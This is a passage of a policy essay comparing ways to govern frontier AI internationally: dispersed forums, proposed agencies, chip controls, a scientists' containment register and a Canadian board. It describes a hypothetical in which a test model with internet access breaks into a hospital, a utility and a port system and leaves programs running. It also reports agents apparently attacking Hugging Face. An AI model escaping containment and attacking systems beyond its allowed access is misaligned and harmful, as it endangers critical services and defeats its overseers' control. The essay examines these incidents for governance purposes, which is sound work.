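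This argument is weak for AI at present. The IMF, the World Bank and the WTO had American support, and Cihon and colleagues concede that these bodies may simply have reflected American power. A world AI body would start without that support. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Reporter.gr's *Το «Group Chat» των ισχυρών του κόσμου για να μπουν κανόνες* points out that the countries pushing hardest for global rules mostly use AI and do not host its leading developers.

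The argument about participation is stronger. Participants have to travel, write reports and provide experts for each forum separately. Between December 2025 and July 2026, meetings on AI took place in San Diego, New Delhi, Geneva, Seoul and Shanghai. The United States can send specialists to any of these, but a small country or a charity has to choose. A single headquarters would reduce this burden, but it would not give poorer countries technical capacity. Kenya is already a member of the Network, but when it and Singapore worked on the same test, Singapore ran the models.

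### Speed and survival

In 1947, nineteen countries took eight months to negotiate a 26 per cent cut in tariffs. The Uruguay Round, which began in 1986, took 125 parties 91 months to achieve a 38 per cent cut, partly because it had more members and partly because it also covered services and intellectual property. Cihon and colleagues expect slow talks when a few states have much more at stake than the rest, or when companies know much more than governments, and both are true of AI.

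So far, however, the informal AI bodies have not been consistently faster than the UN. The Network published its first joint test six months after the Seoul summit, but its first guidance took 26 months. The UN's scientific panel published its first report 22 months after governments promised to create it. Small groups of experts seem to start work quickly but, like other bodies, take a long time to agree on a text.

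Members of a network have more freedom to experiment. France, for example, could try its own instructions for the automated judges without delaying the agent exercise. A central regulator would normally have to choose one method for everyone, possibly before anyone knew which was better.

Dispersed bodies should also survive shocks better, since one can collapse without bringing down the others. The agent exercise, for example, went ahead without the United States. Cihon and colleagues warn that a failed central body could discredit later attempts, or survive in a useless form and obstruct them. But the AI bodies are less independent of each other than they look, because they all rely on the same few developers, most of them American. A single order from Washington in June therefore worried institutes on several continents.

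Company influence is a problem under both arrangements. Cihon and colleagues cite undue corporate influence in the World Health Organization during the 2009 flu pandemic, and a central body gives lobbyists a single target. But when there are many forums, large companies can attend them all while few of their critics can, and AI developers also supply much of the evidence. Dispersed bodies are also harder to hold to account. If ten agencies privately agree on a poor testing method, a parliament can question only its own official, who can blame the other nine agencies.

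### Strict rules or many members

Stricter treaties usually attract fewer members. The Paris climate negotiators chose loose rules, and the United States still left. Agreement on AI should be easier because so few countries host frontier developers, but a small membership helps only if the members want strict rules. The US-China dialogue has only two members, and they have not even defined an incident.

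Cihon and colleagues also discuss splitting a subject into separate agreements so that powerful states can join some of them. I think this is the best argument for dispersal in AI governance. The Trump administration would be very unlikely to accept a general AI treaty, but it agreed to exchange warnings with China.

Forum shopping has mostly favoured the strong. Rich countries moved intellectual property from one UN body to another and then to the WTO, over the protests of developing countries. Campaigners sometimes use it too, as when frustration with slow talks on landmines led them to help bring about a separate treaty banning the weapons. A central AI body would prevent forum shopping only if the United States and China had too much to lose by ignoring it.

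Coordination does not always need a central body either. Several trade agreements merged into the WTO, although this took decades. Cihon and colleagues suggested monitoring whether AI bodies contradict each other, whether they coordinate, and whether they fill gaps without being told to. As of late 2026, there are few outright contradictions, partly because most of the texts are not binding. The Network has coordinated some testing methods. The clearest gap is in incident reporting, since no worldwide body receives reports from all the leading developers.

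### Proposals for new institutions

In 2018 Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI. The United States blocked it in the G7 the following year, and the work moved to the OECD.

In 2023, Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, described four possible institutions. A *Commission on Frontier AI* would assess the science, which the UN panel now does. An *Advanced AI Governance Organization* would set standards, help countries apply them, and perhaps check compliance. A *Frontier AI Collaborative*, run jointly by governments and companies, would give poorer countries access to advanced models. An *AI Safety Project* would bring leading researchers together and supply them with computers and models.

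The second of these would have the most influence over developers. Ho and colleagues compare it to civil aviation, where states can refuse flights from countries whose safety oversight does not meet international standards. Governments could similarly refuse AI products from countries that the organisation had not certified. The organisation would only certify countries, leaving enforcement to national governments.

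The research project resembles what others call a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory. People mean very different things by this phrase, and RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five versions. Any version that studied frontier models would need either access to developers' models or enough money to train its own.

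Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, combines four institutions, starting with national law:

- Governments regulate training that uses more than a set amount of computing, for instance 10²⁶ calculations. Developers first only notify the government, but may later need approval before training and again before release.
- An International AI Agency harmonises these national rules and monitors whether countries apply them.
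- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, countries without certified rules cannot import the most advanced chips.
- The United States and its allies carry out frontier training together in a public-private partnership.

Auditors could look for secret training by sending coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A late response may mean that a chip is being used for an undeclared model, though the test doesn't show auditors the work itself.

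The plan depends on scarce chips. According to Belfield, many steps in the supply chain have only one to three companies, while each item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's dual-use list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But Belfield concedes that the plan would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large concentrations of chips unnecessary.

The agreement also poses a political difficulty. The United States can already restrict chip exports on its own, but it would have to let an agency certify countries that it might prefer to exclude. The allied partnership would add to the difficulty, because the agency's most powerful member would also lead the largest project the agency supervises. China would then have good reason to doubt the agency's neutrality and to make more of its own chips.

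### The scientists' letter and Canada's board

On 13 October 2026, scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter on AI models that can carry out cyberattacks. They want an international body to set *containment* standards, which limit what a model can reach and do from the computers it runs on. As a first step, they want developers to keep such models disconnected from outside networks (CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*). Developers would also report every containment failure to the body, which would eventually publish the reports (BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

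In September 2024, scientists proposed that national authorities respond to incidents and cooperate, and that an international body follow in the long term (Fortune, 2024). The new letter gives the international body a much more immediate role. But the news site Arab48 notes that the letter gives the body no legal authority over any laboratory and leaves its design to later consultation with governments and experts.

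Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed, compared the idea to the way the whole aviation industry learns from accident investigations. He added that countries can share reports without adopting the same regulations. This makes the proposal more realistic than most, since governments could start collecting reports before agreeing on how to regulate AI.

Existing figures are a poor substitute. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), which favours a UN-centred system, uses an OECD database to show AI incidents rising from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The database relies on news reports, so some of the increase reflects greater press attention, and it misses incidents that companies have kept quiet.

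The letter calls some recent break-ins "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", according to *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI*. Yann LeCun, who did not sign, also regards them mainly as engineering failures. He and the signatories disagree about how dangerous AI is, but a standard and a register are useful against engineering failures too. Whether the standard and register need to be international is a harder question. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, thinks the AI Act is sufficient. The Act may be sufficient for models sold in Europe, but it does not give Kenya or Britain a right to be warned.

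Governments have been vaguer. Canada, Germany, Norway, South Africa and 16 other countries said in September that UN members should explore an institution able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Canada also wants a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. On 3 December Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the board urgent but would not confirm that it will be set up (Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026)).

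Canada's model is the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the world's financial system and makes non-binding recommendations. Those recommendations matter because the central banks and regulators on the board can impose rules on banks in their own countries. Most AI institutes have no such power over developers, so a copy of the board would lack the power that makes the original useful.

| Proposal | Who would decide | What it could compel |
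|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Governments on its mandate, scientists on most of the content | Nothing |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Governments, possibly with companies and others | Nothing directly, but members could refuse uncertified imports |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments and companies as partners | Conditions on access to its models |
| AI Safety Project | Probably its funders and researchers | Nothing |
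| Belfield's agency and chip agreement | Member governments, especially those that control chip exports | National rules, by withholding chips |
| Scientists' containment body | Not yet settled | Nothing without new laws |
| Technology stability board | Probably member governments | Nothing, if it copies the financial board |

### Do formal institutions perform better?

Jon Birger Skjærseth, Olav Schram Stokke and Jørgen Wettestad (2006) compared binding and non-binding agreements on North Sea pollution, air pollution and fishing subsidies. Governments set more ambitious goals in the non-binding agreements, mainly because they had more freedom to choose the participants and sectors. Binding rules were more likely to change behaviour, partly because they came with closer checks on what governments did, though the researchers thought an informal body could also organise such checks. Three cases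 cannot settle the matter, but they suggest that informal groups are good at setting ambitious goals and that binding law may later be needed to carry them out.

Steven Hoffman and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties and statistically analyzed the 82 better studies. Treaties on trade and finance generally had their intended effects, but most others did not. Enforcement was the only design feature that seemed likely to improve those other treaties. These findings suggest that an AI treaty without penalties may not achieve its aims, although the review did not test whether informal networks would have done better on the same problems.

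Ranjit Lall (2017) studied about 50 international organisations, measuring their performance partly by governments' official evaluations. Those with more independence from their member states performed better. A founding treaty could not guarantee that independence, which came partly from alliances with private groups and other organisations. If this also holds for AI, a central agency would work better with some of the outside partners that people associate with networks. (Governments' evaluations may of course also reward organisations that donors happen to like.)

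### An incident in three countries

Suppose an American developer is testing an unreleased model as an agent on a Friday night, and a badly configured server gives the model access to the internet. By Saturday morning the model has broken into a German hospital, a British water company and the customs system at the port of Mombasa in Kenya, and has left programs running in all three. Each victim knows only about the intrusion into its own systems.

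Under present arrangements, the victims report to their national cybersecurity agencies, within 24 hours in Germany and Kenya. These agencies often exchange technical traces of attacks, so they might connect the three cases within a few days. But they might not know that an AI model was responsible.

The developer has separate reporting duties. The American government has said that developers must report security incidents, so it would probably hear first. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and the code of practice gives them two days to report a severe disruption of critical infrastructure. But the developer could argue that this duty does not cover a model it has never put on the European market. British officials might get a call from someone they know at the company, while Kenyan officials would be least likely to get one.

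Once the developer notices, it can stop the model in minutes. The US government could put heavy pressure on the developer, but the export controls it used in June apply poorly to tests on a company's own American computers. The European Commission can withdraw a model from the EU market but cannot switch off a server in Texas. Britain and Kenya can only disconnect their own systems.

Suppose the scientists' register exists and the developer must report to it. Kenya would get the warning as soon as Germany did, along with details that help its engineers find the programs left behind. But the register would still have no power to halt the model, and its staff would have to protect a file of unrepaired weaknesses that many intelligence agencies would want to read.

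A stronger agency could halt the test itself. Because a vote might take days, the agency's director could order a 72-hour stop that stood unless three-quarters of a council voted against it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule for inspections. American courts or police would still have to enforce the order, so the developer could carry on if the US government disagreed with it. The director might also stop the wrong model, at great cost to a company that had done nothing wrong.

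| | Present arrangements | Register only | Agency with power to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears from the developer first? | Probably Washington | The register and Washington | The agency and Washington |
| Does Kenya get a warning? | Only if someone passes it on | Yes, once the developer reports | Yes, once the developer reports |
| Who can stop the model? | The developer, perhaps under American pressure | The same | The agency too, if the United States enforces its order |
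| Where is it most likely to fail? | Nobody connects the three cases | The developer reports late or leaves things out | Washington refuses to enforce the order |

All three arrangements depend on the developer knowing what its model has done. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had attacked its systems. OpenAI found only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents were probably responsible. A duty to report would not have helped during that week, because OpenAI did not know it had anything to report. Properly isolating the test might have prevented the attack, and a national government can require such isolation without waiting for an international body.
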